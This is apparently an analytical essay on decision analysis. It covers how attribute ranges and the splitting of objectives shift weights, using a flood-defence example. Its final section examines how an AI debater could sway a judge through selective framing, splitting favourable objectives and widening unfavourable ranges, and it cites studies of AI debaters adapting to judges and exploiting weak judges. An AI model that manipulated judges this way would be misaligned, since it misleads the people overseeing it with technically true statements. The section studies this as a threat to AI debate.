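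The wall and the wetland still cost 20 and 40 million euros, but on the longer scale their cost scores are 0.875 and 0.625, so the gap between those scores has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.25. If the judge keeps the weights at 0.4 for cost and 0.3 each for homes and nature, the wall scores 0.605 overall and the wetland 0.670. The wetland, which was 0.035 behind, now leads by 0.065. The unchanged weights also imply that a hectare is worth 300,000 euros, up from 150,000, and a protected home 15,000, up from 7,500.

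A consistent judge would double the weight on cost relative to the other two, as the range rule requires. After renormalising, the weights are 0.571, 0.214 and 0.214, and the wall leads by 0.025. If the judge multiplies the cost weight by m, the wall's lead before renormalising is 0.1m − 0.165, so the wall leads only if the cost weight rises by more than 65% relative to the others.

Steele and colleagues (2009), in *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making*, show that if the weights stay constant, the ranking of the options can depend on the scoring scales the analyst picks. This applies to any method that averages weighted scores, including AHP. An analyst who collects weights first and sets the scales later may therefore decide the outcome by accident.

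### The range sensitivity index

Von Nitzsch and Weber introduced the range sensitivity index (RSI) in 1993 to measure how much of the required adjustment people make. It uses odds, w/(1 − w), which are an attribute's weight divided by the combined weight of all the others. In the form that follows from the appendix to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, the index is

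RSI = (observed odds − original odds) / (required odds − original odds)

The original odds come from the weight before the range changed, the observed odds from the weight the judge gives afterwards, and the required odds from the weight a consistent judge would give. For cost in the flood case, the original odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, and the required odds are 0.571/0.429, or 1.333. A judge who raises the weight on cost to 0.5 has observed odds of 1, so the RSI is 0.5. A judge who leaves it at 0.4 has an RSI of 0. The index is negative if the weight moves the wrong way, and above 1 if it moves too far.

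If values are linear, doubling a range should double the odds, whatever the other weights are. The RSI is then the share of the required increase that the judge makes, so the 65% needed to save the wall is an RSI of 0.65.

The index has two weaknesses. First, the required odds depend on how the judge values the new part of the scale. If the jump from 50 to 90 million would bankrupt the city, the weight on cost should more than double, and a researcher who assumes linear values will set the required odds too low. Second, when the range changes only a little, the required and original odds are close together, so a small random variation in the judge's answer produces an extreme RSI.

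### What people do when the range changes

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, asked 24 psychology students to use SMART to evaluate five apartments and five sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, each described on six attributes. The students received instructions to take ranges into account, along with an explanation of what a weight meant and a worked example about cars. They then did both problems again with a different range on one attribute. For example, the number of break-ins a year ran from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other.

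The researchers used each student's own scores to calculate the weight that student should have given, so they did not need to assume linear values. Four students could not follow the instructions. The remaining 20 gave 40 revised weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, about as many as chance would produce. Most of those 19 moved too little, and only one of the 40 was correct.

The required changes were small, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, so inconsistency between attempts could have hidden some real sensitivity. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore ran a second experiment with 69 students and a much simpler problem. Three cars differed only in fuel economy (10, 20 or 30 miles per gallon) and heaviness. The experimenter had given fuel economy a weight of 0.667 and heaviness 0.333. The students were then told that someone had found a way to double every car's fuel economy,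 and that the experimenter's scores for the three cars would stay at 0, 50 and 100. They were asked whether the weights should change.

The correct answer is 0.8 and 0.2. Of the 34 students who got the question in this form, 24 said that nothing should change and five gave the correct weights. The other 35 were told that the weights had to change and were asked for a new ratio. This wording seems to have confused them, since 14 moved the ratio in the wrong direction and only seven in the right one.

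Some of those 14 may have been thinking about fuel bills. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3, so a student who thought this way would have wanted to lower the weight. The scores in the question ruled that reading out, however, and it does not help explain the 24 who would have left the weights alone.

Later researchers found more adjustment, but still too little. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two methods and found under-adjustment with both. Monat, who collected the published figures, gives its RSIs as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Monat also lists a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler, with RSIs of 0.07 to 0.73 and the same mean.

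People show a similar insensitivity when they name a price. In a study cited in *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000), people said they would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If the price is treated as the odds, tripling the range raised the odds by a fifth, which is an RSI of 0.1. The second and third reductions of 4 in 100,000 may be worth somewhat less than the first, but hardly that much less. Baron suggests that all the known forms of insensitivity could be a single tendency to give the same answer regardless of the question.

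### Sensitivity depends on the question

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights. In the job offers that Baron describes, starting salary ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and vacation ranged either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. The second vacation range is twice as wide as the first, so vacation's weight relative to salary should double if every day has the same value.

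When people rated importance directly, the weight on vacation hardly changed with the range. Monat puts the RSI at 0.12, compared with 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for tradeoffs. Fischer explained the differences with his value comparison hypothesis, which holds that weights follow the range more closely the more a task forces people to compare differences in value across attributes.

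The three tasks differ in how easily people can ignore the range. Somebody rating the importance of vacation can answer without looking at the number of days. In swing weighting, people compare 20 extra days with $10,000, and in a tradeoff they state how much salary those days are worth. Ignoring the number of days is harder in these two tasks, though evidently still possible.

Von Nitzsch and Weber's 1993 experiment also fits this account. They found less bias when they used regression to infer weights from people's overall evaluations than when people stated the ratios between weights directly. Evaluating a complete option means weighing its good points against its bad ones, so the comparison is hard to avoid.

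Tradeoffs can follow the range well and still get the weights wrong. Fischer found that they gave more weight to the most important attribute than either of the other methods did. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, suggests that this attribute may act as an anchor.

The next table applies these published RSIs to the flood decision after the 90 million plan has doubled the cost range.

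| Weighting method | RSI | Weight on cost | Euros per hectare | Wall's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.400 | 300,000 | −0.065 |
| Direct importance ratings | 0.12 | 0.427 | 268,000 | −0.051 |
| Mean of the 1993 and 2005 studies | 0.34 | 0.472 | 224,000 | −0.027 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.519 | 185,000 | −0.002 |
| Tradeoffs, lowest | 0.63 | 0.521 | 184,000 | −0.002 |
| Tradeoffs, highest | 0.78 | 0.543 | 169,000 | 0.010 |
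| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.571 | 150,000 | 0.025 |

The wall still ranks first only with the best tradeoff result, but its lead was narrow to begin with. In most decisions, insensitivity of this size does less harm. When Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt compared the students' revised weights with the correct ones, the best option differed in only three of the 40 cases. Monat also accepts that low RSIs often leave the conclusion unchanged, but he expects serious errors when the options lie close together on a heavily weighted attribute.

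### Judging whole options

A judge who only picks a plan never states a weight, so there may be none to adjust. An irrelevant option can still change the verdict, but only if it changes how many euros the judge would trade for a hectare.

Beattie and Baron (1991) found that attribute weights were insensitive to the range in five of six experiments. Baron explains that participants rated complete items that varied on two attributes, and that the researchers calculated from the ratings how much of one attribute made up for a change in the other. This exchange rate should not change with the range. A judge who values a hectare at 150,000 euros on both cost scales has an RSI of 1. The five null results are therefore evidence that people can be consistent when they rate whole options, although Monat lists the study among the failures because the weights were insensitive to the range. In the sixth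 experiment, the attributes were arbitrary scores for leadership and interpersonal skills, and people had little besides the range from which to judge what a score meant.

Mellers and Cooke (1994), as Baron reports, did find range effects, even with simple attributes such as an apartment's distance from campus. Baron also found that exchange rates depend on the size of the numbers involved. He asked 53 people how much extra travel they would accept to get a lower price, and how much they would pay to travel less. They valued an hour at nearly twice as many dollars when buying a television as when buying a CD player, with the television's price and the price differences both three times as large. People seem to judge a saving as a proportion of the price. The 90 million plan raises both the range of costs and the highest cost, so either effect could make the 20 million difference between the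 wall and the wetland look smaller.

Economists have found something similar in purchases. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high-quality and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory. When higher prices widened the range, participants bought more. Somerville estimates that the average participant would pay about 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added. This supports the theory of relative thinking, in which a fixed difference looks smaller against a wider range. In the flood case, relative thinking would favour the wetland, as unadjusted weights do.

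A rival theory, focusing, predicts the opposite. It holds that people attend most to the attributes on which the options differ most, so a wide range of costs would make the judge care more about each euro. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested the two theories on about 1,600 people, who ranked four work contracts. Two were the same for everybody, with one offering more pay for more work than the other. The other two widened either the range of pay or the range of effort.

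When the contracts had only two attributes (pay and one kind of task), stretching the range had no detectable effect on how people ranked the two fixed contracts. With four attributes, people gave extra weight to whichever attribute had the wide range. People under time pressure did the same even with two attributes. Bondi and colleagues conclude that focusing becomes dominant as choices get more complex or people get more hurried.

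So the effect on an unaided verdict could go either way. A judge who states weights and fails to adjust them will undervalue each euro on the longer cost scale. A judge who picks a plan after hearing a long and complicated case may overvalue each euro, and the pumping scheme would then help the wall. We can't infer which way the council would lean from Bondi and colleagues' experiment, because three objectives fall between the two conditions they compared and hectares are not units of paid work.

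### General and local importance

Some researchers dispute that keeping the same weight is a mistake. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt point out that people can usually rank attributes by importance before they have seen any options. "Importance" seems to refer to something stable, as when somebody says that money always comes first. They suggest that people have a plausible set of options and ranges in mind, and see no reason to change their weights unless the world changes enough to alter that set. On this view, the students who refused to revise the weights for the cars were answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

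Stewart and Ely drew a similar conclusion in a 1984 study of pollution control, which Monat cites. The weights in their study violated the range rule even though they used swing weighting, and they took these weights to express general attitudes towards the criteria. Beattie and Baron thought that people may hold a "true weight" that does not vary with context, perhaps for moral reasons. Monat thinks people also resist changing their weights because doing so makes their values look opportunistic.

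His example is the design of a bridge. If every design exceeds the safety standard by a wide margin, the remaining differences in safety may deserve almost no weight. An analyst would read a safety weight of 0.02 as a statement about those small differences, but to everybody else it looks like an admission that the engineers don't care about safety.

The opposing argument is that the analyst multiplies the weight by a score, and a score difference of 0.25 on cost means 10 million euros on the old scale and 20 million on the new one. A weight of 0.4 therefore cannot express the same preference on both scales, however sincerely the judge holds it. Baron quotes Ralph Keeney, one of the founders of the theory, who called neglect of the range "the most common critical mistake". Weber and Borcherding surveyed the experiments in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision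 making* (1993). According to Monat, they concluded that analysts should stop using methods that rely on judgments of importance. Monat considers this conclusion unfounded.

Much of the dispute is about whether people have a particular range in mind when they judge how important an objective is in general. Suppose a council member says nature is half as important as cost. If the member is thinking of specific ranges of hectares and euros, the analyst can find out what they are and build the scales to match. If the statement only expresses an attitude, it has no correct scale, and the analyst needs to ask a different question.

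The evidence is mixed on whether people have a range in mind when they judge importance. Monat gives the example of someone who says that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money. If offered trillions of dollars for the life of a mass murderer, that person would probably reply that they didn't mean amounts or people like that, which suggests that they had some range in mind. But Goldstein found in 1990 that graduate students choosing apartments changed their stated weights when the range of rents changed, and concluded that people do not hold to a global interpretation of importance. Von Nitzsch and Weber also tried weights based on an "intuitive range" and found them no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Monat objects that they never asked people for the extremes they had in mind.

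People who rate importance directly can reasonably answer in terms of general importance, because the question doesn't mention a particular change. This defence is weaker for swing weighting and tradeoffs, which ask about specific amounts, such as 20 days of vacation compared with $10,000 of salary. An RSI of 0.62 means that more than a third of the required adjustment is still missing.

### Letting the judge set the scale

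Monat proposes keeping weights based on general importance and changing the scales instead. He starts with a buyer choosing among three cars, who gives price a weight of 0.7 and each of the other attributes 0.1.

| | Weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (dollars) | 0.7 | 16,100 | 16,000 | 15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
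| Style (0–10) | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

On local scales, which run from the worst to the best of these three cars, the Cavalier gets 10 points for price and 0 for everything else, and the Accord gets the reverse. With the weights unchanged, the Cavalier scores 7.0, the Saturn 4.1 and the Accord 3.0, so the buyer ends up with the worst car to save 200 dollars. The weights are wrong for these scales because they imply that a point of performance is worth less than ten dollars.

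If the buyer was really thinking of car prices that span 8,000 dollars, adjusting all four weights for their ranges cuts the weight on price from 0.7 to about 0.18, and the Accord wins easily. Partial adjustment may not be enough. Monat shows that with an RSI of 0.62, price still has a weight of 0.507 and the Cavalier wins by 5.07 to 4.94. The Accord has the top score on everything except price, so it wins only once the weight on price falls below one half, which takes an RSI of about 0.63. Monat chose nearly equal prices and a very heavy weight on price to produce this failure, so the example shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are.

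He proposes a method he calls global scaling, which doesn't require the buyer to adjust any weights. The analyst asks the buyer which price would be terrible and which would be excellent, and uses those prices as the ends of the scale. If the buyer answers $20,000 and $12,000, the three cars score 4.875, 5.000 and 5.125 on price. If the analyst scales fuel economy the same way, with ends at 12 and 35 miles per gallon, and leaves performance and style on their 0–10 scales, the original weights give the Accord 5.5, the Saturn 5.0 and the Cavalier 4.9.

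Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had suggested much the same thing in 1978, proposing that ranges be defined to cover a plausible set of options instead of the available ones. Monat tested this by giving 42 students and staff at his university a similar choice among cars costing around 23,000 dollars, and comparing importance weights on global scales with swing weights on local ones. Both methods nearly always ranked the Accord first. Global scaling also ranked the Saturn above the Cavalier for everybody, but swing weighting reversed that order for six people. In a similar test with televisions, global scaling ranked the second and third sets as Monat expected for all participants, and swing weighting did so for 77%. With electric guitars, he found no significant difference.

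This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Monat changed the scales and the weighting question together, so we can't tell which change mattered. His standard for a correct answer is also debatable. The Cavalier was 100 dollars cheaper than the Saturn, one mile per gallon worse and one point lower on style, and a buyer who prefers to save the 100 dollars has not made a mistake. Monat also reports that people gave the 200-dollar price range a median swing weight of 0.33 when the two methods disagreed about the cars, and 0.11 when the methods agreed. He takes this as a sign that people adjusted too little. But a heavy weight on price is what puts the Cavalier ahead, so the two groups would have differed in this way whatever the cause.

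Monat's method also requires the extremes of each scale to match the range the person had in mind when giving the weights, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that people have such ranges in mind. His participants named anything from 22,000 to 60,000 dollars as a terrible price for a family car. All three cars on offer cost more than 22,000 dollars, so their prices were worse than the bottom of the scale for anyone who gave that figure. Monat expects the extremes to change with experience and says they may be open to anchoring.

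In the flood case, global scaling works well if the judge has fixed the extremes before the consultant arrives. With 10 million euros as excellent and 50 million as terrible, the pumping scheme scores −1 on cost, and the wall stays ahead by 0.035. But that lead depends on the two figures. With the weights fixed at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the wall wins only if the extremes are less than about 48.5 million euros apart. If the judge calls 60 million terrible instead of 50 million, the wetland wins, and a judge who has just read about a 90 million euro plan could easily name the higher figure.

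## When reframing objectives is legitimate

A judge who reads about the 90 million euro pumping scheme and then calls 60 million a terrible price may have been swayed by an irrelevant number, or may have learned something about what flood protection costs. The consistency rules can't be used to tell which happened. They also can't be used to decide which weight to correct for the judge with L = 0.3, who gave nature 0.31 when it was listed on one line and 0.36 when it was split across two.

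The terms researchers use for splitting effects imply which weight is correct. Weber and colleagues called the higher weight of a split objective an overweighting bias, which makes the merged weight the standard. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues warn of an "inverse splitting bias", in which two objectives get less weight after an analyst merges them. This is the same difference in weight, measured against the split weight instead.

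### The case against the merged weight

A short label can lead judges to overlook things they care about. A judge who reads "nature" may picture birds and forget about fish or drinking water. The weight they assign then covers only what came to mind, and a longer list corrects that weight.

People often forget objectives that matter to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had all made recently. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28. The 62 who completed the task correctly had listed 7.4 objectives on average, but they ticked 13.6, including 7.6 they had not listed. When they ranked the items, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10% had missed the most important one.

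This is fairly strong evidence that short lists leave things out, though the master list may have caused some of the effect. The students ranked the items only after seeing the list, and an item can seem relevant because it has been printed, as in the salience explanation of the splitting bias. The students had also missed whole objectives, whereas "nature" is at least on the city's list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) distinguish two failures. People may not think broadly enough to cover all the relevant objectives, or deeply enough to spell out every objective within the range they do consider. The second failure is closer to the flood case, because a vague label like "nature" makes it more likely.

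### The case against the split weight

Any objective can be divided, and the number of parts depends on who writes the list. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues note that stakeholders describe their own field in detail, that ecologists want all their indicators included, and that people add objectives likely to favour the option they already prefer. The split weight therefore can't be assumed correct, because that would make the value of a hectare depend on how many ecologists helped write the list.

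The split weight is also unstable, because splitting other objectives can reverse the gain, and neither change requires anyone to learn anything about nature. Suppose an engineer responds to the marsh and meadow lines by dividing homes into two districts, and the treasurer divides cost into construction and maintenance. Each objective now has two of the six lines. In the anchor-and-adjust model, nature's weight falls from 0.36 back to 0.31, and the wall wins again if each option scores the same on both parts of an objective.

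Long lists of objectives can also obscure the most important ones. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed 61 applications and describe three that had 17 to 27 lowest-level objectives. In those three, the five to eight least important objectives together weighed as much as the most important one. Marttunen and colleagues accept that these weights may have reflected the participants' real opinions, and say there is no threshold for judging a weight too high or too low.

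The merged and split weights may both be wrong. In the simplified version of Jacobi and Hobbs's model, if a judge's real weight on nature is w, the measured weight is off by L(1/3 − w) when nature is merged into one line out of three, and by L(1/2 − w) when it is split into two lines out of four. The merged weight is therefore closer to the truth when w is below 5/12 (about 0.42), and the split weight is closer when w is above that. For example, merging is more accurate for a judge whose real weight is 0.30, and splitting is more accurate for one whose real weight is 0.45. Even if the model is entirely correct, it does not support a general rule in favour of merging or splitting.

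### Preferences formed by the questions

On another view, people partly construct their preferences while they answer, so there may be no real weight to recover. Morton and Fasolo, citing the psychologist Paul Slovic, report that answers to the same underlying question can vary dramatically with the context. In one experiment they describe, people chose between a job with more social contact and one with a shorter commute. The shorter commute was chosen by 70% of people when their present job was isolated but close to home, compared with 33% when it was sociable but far away.

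In *Framing*, Grüne-Yanoff (2016) argues that such changes cast doubt on whether the preferences are authentic, and that nobody can analyse a decision without framing it somehow. This seems plausible for a council member who has never had to put a price on a hectare. The one-line and two-line lists would then be two ways of arriving at a number, and neither 0.31 nor 0.36 would be the true one.

But the same council member may still be sure that 20,000 euros a hectare is too little and 500,000 too much. Keeney and Raiffa, whom Baron quotes, expected people to feel "fuzzier" about some of their answers than others, so that they can usually become consistent without giving up anything they feel strongly about. A presentation that leads a judge to a value outside limits like these conflicts with a preference the judge already has.

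Within the limits, people can't complain that a presentation moved the judge away from the true weight, but they can object to how it influenced the judge. It is manipulation if somebody chose the list of objectives for its effect on the weights, and that effect would disappear if the judge saw the alternative list. The judge would then disown the verdict, even if they had no weight beforehand. An analyst who splits "nature" into several objectives out of habit can cause the same shift without manipulating anybody, but the resulting weight is no more reliable.

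### A side-by-side test

This suggests that a reframing is legitimate to the extent that the judge would keep the new weights after seeing both presentations side by side and learning that they describe the same outcomes.

The test should use implied exchange rates, because a correct weight has to change when its range does. The share of the shift that survives is then

share kept = (final rate − old rate) / (new rate − old rate)

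Suppose splitting the nature objective raises the value of a hectare from 163,000 to 203,000 euros, and the judge settles on 171,000 after comparing the lists of objectives with and without the split. The judge keeps 8,000 of the 40,000 euro increase, or a fifth, so the other four fifths of the shift was illegitimate.

Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, ran an early version of this comparison. Thirty-one students answered two versions of nine decision problems, with other problems in between. They then saw both versions of each problem together and said whether the two situations should be treated the same way. In one problem, the students chose between health programmes for a disease expected to kill 600 people, with the results described as lives saved in one version and as deaths in the other. Although 65% of the students answered the two versions differently, only 10%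 thought the situations should be treated differently. Frisch calls this a true framing effect.

In another pair of problems, the students imagined they had developed tennis elbow and estimated how often they would still play. Most gave a higher number if they had paid 300 dollars to join a club, and most also thought the payment should make a difference, so Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect. Under the side-by-side test, the shift in the tennis problem would be legitimate, while the shift in the disease problem would not.

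Baron did something similar with judgments of health but, unlike Frisch, asked people to answer again. In one of his experiments, 58 people compared how bad conditions were in groups of three, such as a splint on a finger, a hand and an arm. The ratio of finger to arm should equal the ratio of finger to hand multiplied by the ratio of hand to arm. When people made the comparisons separately, by trading days with one condition against days with another, the two figures differed by an average factor of about 2.8. The factor fell to 1.9 when they answered again with all three comparisons on one screen, and to 1.5 when they also saw one way of making the answers agree, which they were free to ignore.

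So people revise when they see their answers together, though they also had a second attempt. The last improvement is harder to interpret because the screen showed specific numbers, and people may have just moved towards them. A fair version of the side-by-side test would show the judge the conflict without suggesting a compromise.

### Five changes to the flood decision

Each change in the table makes the wetland win instead of the wall. The judge in the top row has an L of 0.3, and the judges in the other rows start from consistent weights of 0.4 for cost, 0.3 for homes and 0.3 for nature.

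| Change to the presentation | Euros per hectare before | Euros per hectare after | What the judge learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature becomes marsh and wet meadow | 163,000 | 203,000 | Nothing |
| Nature becomes wildlife and drinking water | 150,000 | 200,000 | The wetland filters the city's water |
| Nature becomes restored wetland and bird habitat | 150,000 | 250,000 | Nothing |
| A 90 million euro scheme doubles the cost range | 150,000 | 300,000 | Nothing |
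| Prices from other cities double the cost range | 150,000 | 200,000 | What similar projects cost |

Once judges see that the 108 hectares of marsh and 72 of wet meadow are the same 180 hectares that have one label on the shorter list, most would probably agree that the total weight should be the same, as Frisch's students did about the lives. The shift in weight then fails the test. But a judge who says "I had forgotten about the meadows" might keep some of the shift, and would be justified in doing so.

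**An unnoticed consequence.** Suppose every restored hectare also filters drinking water, a benefit the judge values at 50,000 euros a hectare but had not considered. The wetland filters water whichever list the judge reads, so the outcomes are the same, but the shorter list omits one of them. Adding it raises the judge's rate to 200,000 euros a hectare, and the judge has good reason to keep that rate. The marsh and meadow split produced almost the same rate, so the size of a shift doesn't show whether it is legitimate.

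Splitting "nature" into two lines, one of them for cleaner drinking water, can both inform the judge and inflate the weight. To separate the two effects, the analyst can also test a single line that includes the fact, "nature, including cleaner drinking water". If the judge values a hectare at 150,000 euros on the original line, 180,000 on the expanded line and 200,000 on two lines, the information accounts for 30,000 of the increase and the extra line for 20,000.

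**Overlapping sub-objectives.** Here the judge values a restored hectare at 150,000 euros, of which 100,000 is for the birds that breed there. When asked separately about restored wetland and bird habitat, the judge answers 150,000 and 100,000. Both answers are right, but the model adds them and counts the birds twice. This can happen even when the judge has no splitting bias, because the error is in the list of objectives. Once the judge knows that the birds are already included, the rate should return to 150,000 euros per hectare.

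Marttunen, Haag and colleagues suggest looking for overlaps by checking which objectives have correlated scores, especially when there are many options. With only two plans, the wall and the wetland, this check is useless because any two attributes on which the plans differ are perfectly correlated. The marsh and meadow scores also rise and fall together here, but listing both doesn't double count anything. Whether two objectives overlap can also depend on the judge. In an example from Bond and colleagues' 2008 paper, some students want to learn only because it will raise their salary, while others value knowledge for its own sake. Listing both knowledge and salary counts one benefit twice for the first group but not for the second.

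**An absurd plan.** This shift appears in the exchange rates but not in the weights, because the judge has left the weight on cost at 0.4. The plan gives no information about what a hectare is worth or what else the city could do with its money, so a judge who has no other reason to double the rate should go back to 150,000.

Now suppose the wider range comes from a survey of other cities, which paid between 10 and 90 million euros for similar projects. Full adjustment requires a weight of 0.571 on cost, but the judge raises it only to 0.5, so the implied value of a hectare rises to 200,000 euros. Baron argues that a range should not normally alter a trade-off, because value depends on what happens, not on which options people considered. Twenty million euros would pay for the same number of schools under either range. But he makes an exception when people need the range to interpret a number,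 as when a teacher grades an exam on a curve and whether a mark of 40 is good depends on the other marks.

The survey may be informative in this way for a judge who did not know whether 40 million euros was a ruinous sum for a city. If that judge still wants to pay 200,000 euros a hectare after seeing both rates, the shift passes. If the survey also shows that walls usually cost far more than 20 million euros, the judge should correct the wall's estimated cost rather than adjust the weights.

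### Where the test gives no clear answer

Some judges will stand by a shift that is a mistake according to the theory. In one pair of problems, Frisch asked people how far they would travel to save five dollars on either a 125-dollar jacket or a 15-dollar calculator. 43% said the two cases should be treated differently, even though the saving is the same. Similar judges might insist that 20 million euros matters less when another plan costs 90 million. Their weights would pass the test, since it measures what people endorse on reflection. Anyone who thinks these judges are wrong would need a separate argument about money.

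Other judges will agree that the two lists deserve the same weight but not know what it should be. Frisch raised this problem too, asking which answer reveals the true preference of a person who accepts that the two versions are equivalent. In the flood case, the winner changes when nature's weight reaches about 0.33, which lies between the judge's two answers, so the test can show that the gap between them is unjustified without settling which option should win.

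The comparison is also a presentation, so its layout may affect the result. A judge might settle on a weight of 0.31 when the short list comes first and 0.36 when the long list does. In that case neither weight has passed, and the judge has no settled preference between the wall and the wetland. Grüne-Yanoff regards comparing framings as a task for argument, which no fixed procedure can replace.

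## How a debater could use splitting and ranges to win

The side-by-side test only works if somebody shows the judge both lists of objectives. In a debate, the people or systems best placed to do that are the two debaters, and each of them gains by showing the list that helps. The argument that splitting and ranges threaten AI debate has five premises:

1. A judge's weights depend on how the objectives are presented.
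2. Debaters control part of the presentation.
3. The opponent does not undo the effect.
4. The judge does not notice it.
5. The shift is large enough to change the verdict.

If all five premises are true, a debater can win without saying anything false or changing what the judge cares about. Some of the premises have better evidence than others, and the one about the opponent is the most doubtful.

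### Five moves for the wetland's advocate

Suppose an AI debater argues for the wetland before a judge whose real preferences narrowly favour the wall. The table lists what the debater could do under each way of weighting.

| Move | What the debater says | Flat weighting | Hierarchical weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a favourable objective | "The wetland gives the city 108 hectares of marsh and 72 of wet meadow" | Works | No effect in the formula, though salience may have one |
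| Merge unfavourable objectives | "Construction costs and flooded homes both cost the city money" | Works | Works if the merged heading is at the top |
| Move an objective up the tree | "Nature is a separate question from flood protection" | No effect, as there are no levels | Works |
| Widen an unfavourable range | "One firm has proposed a scheme for 90 million euros" | Works | Works |
| Narrow a favourable range | "Every plan leaves between 20 and 180 hectares of nature" | Works | Works |

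Splitting nature into two lines or merging the other objectives into one increases nature's share of the lines. When L, the pull towards equal weights, is 0.4 and each objective has one line, the judge gives nature a weight of 0.313 and the wall leads by 0.014. Splitting nature in two raises its weight to 0.38, and the wetland leads by 0.064. Merging cost and homes into a single line, "the economic case", also raises nature's weight to 0.38, because nature is then one of two lines. The wetland then leads by 0.060, assuming the judge still weighs cost against homes correctly within the merged line.

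Under hierarchical weighting, splitting nature into marsh and meadow only divides the weight nature has already received, so a debater has to change the headings instead. With cost and public benefits as the headings, the wall leads by 0.066 at L = 0.4. If the headings are instead flood protection, which covers cost and homes, and nature, the wetland leads by 0.065. Both trees contain the same three objectives with the same ranges, so hierarchical weighting is a poor defence if a debater gets to draw the tree.

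Changing the ranges works under both procedures because in each the judge gives a weight to a range. A judge who doesn't adjust the weight when the range changes will value each unit less if the range widens and more if it narrows. The wetland's advocate therefore wants a wide range for cost and a narrow one for nature. Bringing up the 90 million euro scheme widens the cost range, and pointing out that every plan leaves between 20 and 180 hectares narrows nature's range from 200 hectares to 160.

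On the shorter scale, the wall scores 0 on nature and the wetland scores 1. If the judge keeps weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the wetland leads by 0.025. A consistent judge would cut the weight on nature by 20% relative to the others. The wall stays ahead if the judge cuts that weight by more than about 8%, which is an RSI of 0.42. The two studies in Monat's list with a mean RSI of 0.34 suggest that many judges would cut it by less than that, if people adjust to narrower ranges about as badly as to wider ones. Changing the range is risky when judges pick a plan without stating weights, because Bondi and colleagues found that a wide range can make people care more about an attribute.

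Every factual statement in the table can be true, including those about the marsh, the meadow and the firm's price. The judge goes wrong by inferring that two kinds of habitat deserve more weight than one, or that 20 million euros has become a smaller sum, and the debater never has to assert either. The case for debate rests on lying being harder than refuting a lie, so it doesn't cover a debater who misleads the judge with true statements.

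### How much the debaters control

The experiments on splitting and ranges support the premise that presentation affects weights, at least on average and when people state their weights. No experiment has measured L in a debate, but 0.4 may be too high there, because a judge only picks a plan and doesn't state weights, which probably makes the splitting bias smaller.

The rules determine how much control the debaters have over the presentation. If the council fixes the objectives and ranges before the debate starts, the debaters can only choose which to emphasise. If the council just asks which plan is better, the judge may see only the objectives and ranges that the debaters present in their speeches.

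AI debaters seem to bring in many considerations when they are free to choose them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared AI and human debates on 60 topics from Chinese competitive debating. They sorted the values behind each argument into ten broad kinds, such as security, tradition and achievement. The AI debates often drew on at least as many kinds as the human debates, and spread them more widely within each turn.

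This support is only indirect, because Li and colleagues described the debates without testing whether the spread of values helped anyone win. Their categories are also much broader than marsh and meadow. Finally, a debater who appeals to six values in one speech may weaken the one that matters most to its case.

There is better evidence that AI debaters adapt to the judge. In their 2025 experiment on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, Carro and colleagues asked four models each question repeatedly and treated each model's answer as its belief. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. Each model then read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it and chose a side to defend. The models frequently switched to the judge's presumed side, but rarely switched without the description.

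All four models nevertheless had higher Elo ratings, a measure of skill based on wins and losses, when they defended the answer they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. A simpler explanation is that the judge was another language model and probably shared many of the debaters' opinions. In the debates themselves, the researchers told the judge to be objective and gave it no persona.

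A second AI model compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the debater's beliefs. It rated the arguments that went against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant, and found that they contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. So a debater that disagrees with its assigned side can still build a good case, even if it wins less often. Splitting may suit such a debater particularly well, because a model that would choose the wall can report the hectares of marsh and meadow without saying anything it believes is false.

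Nobody has shown that AI debaters discover splitting or range moves by themselves, but they would not need to know the psychology to do so. If training rewards a model for winning, and longer lists of environmental benefits win more often, training will favour longer lists. Carro and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

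### The opponent's reply

The wall's advocate can use the same moves. The next table starts from the judge with L = 0.4 and assumes that each option scores the same on every part of an objective. The first column gives the number of lines for cost, homes and nature, in that order.

| Lines | Cost | Homes | Nature | Wall's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.373 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.014 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.340 | 0.280 | 0.380 | −0.064 |
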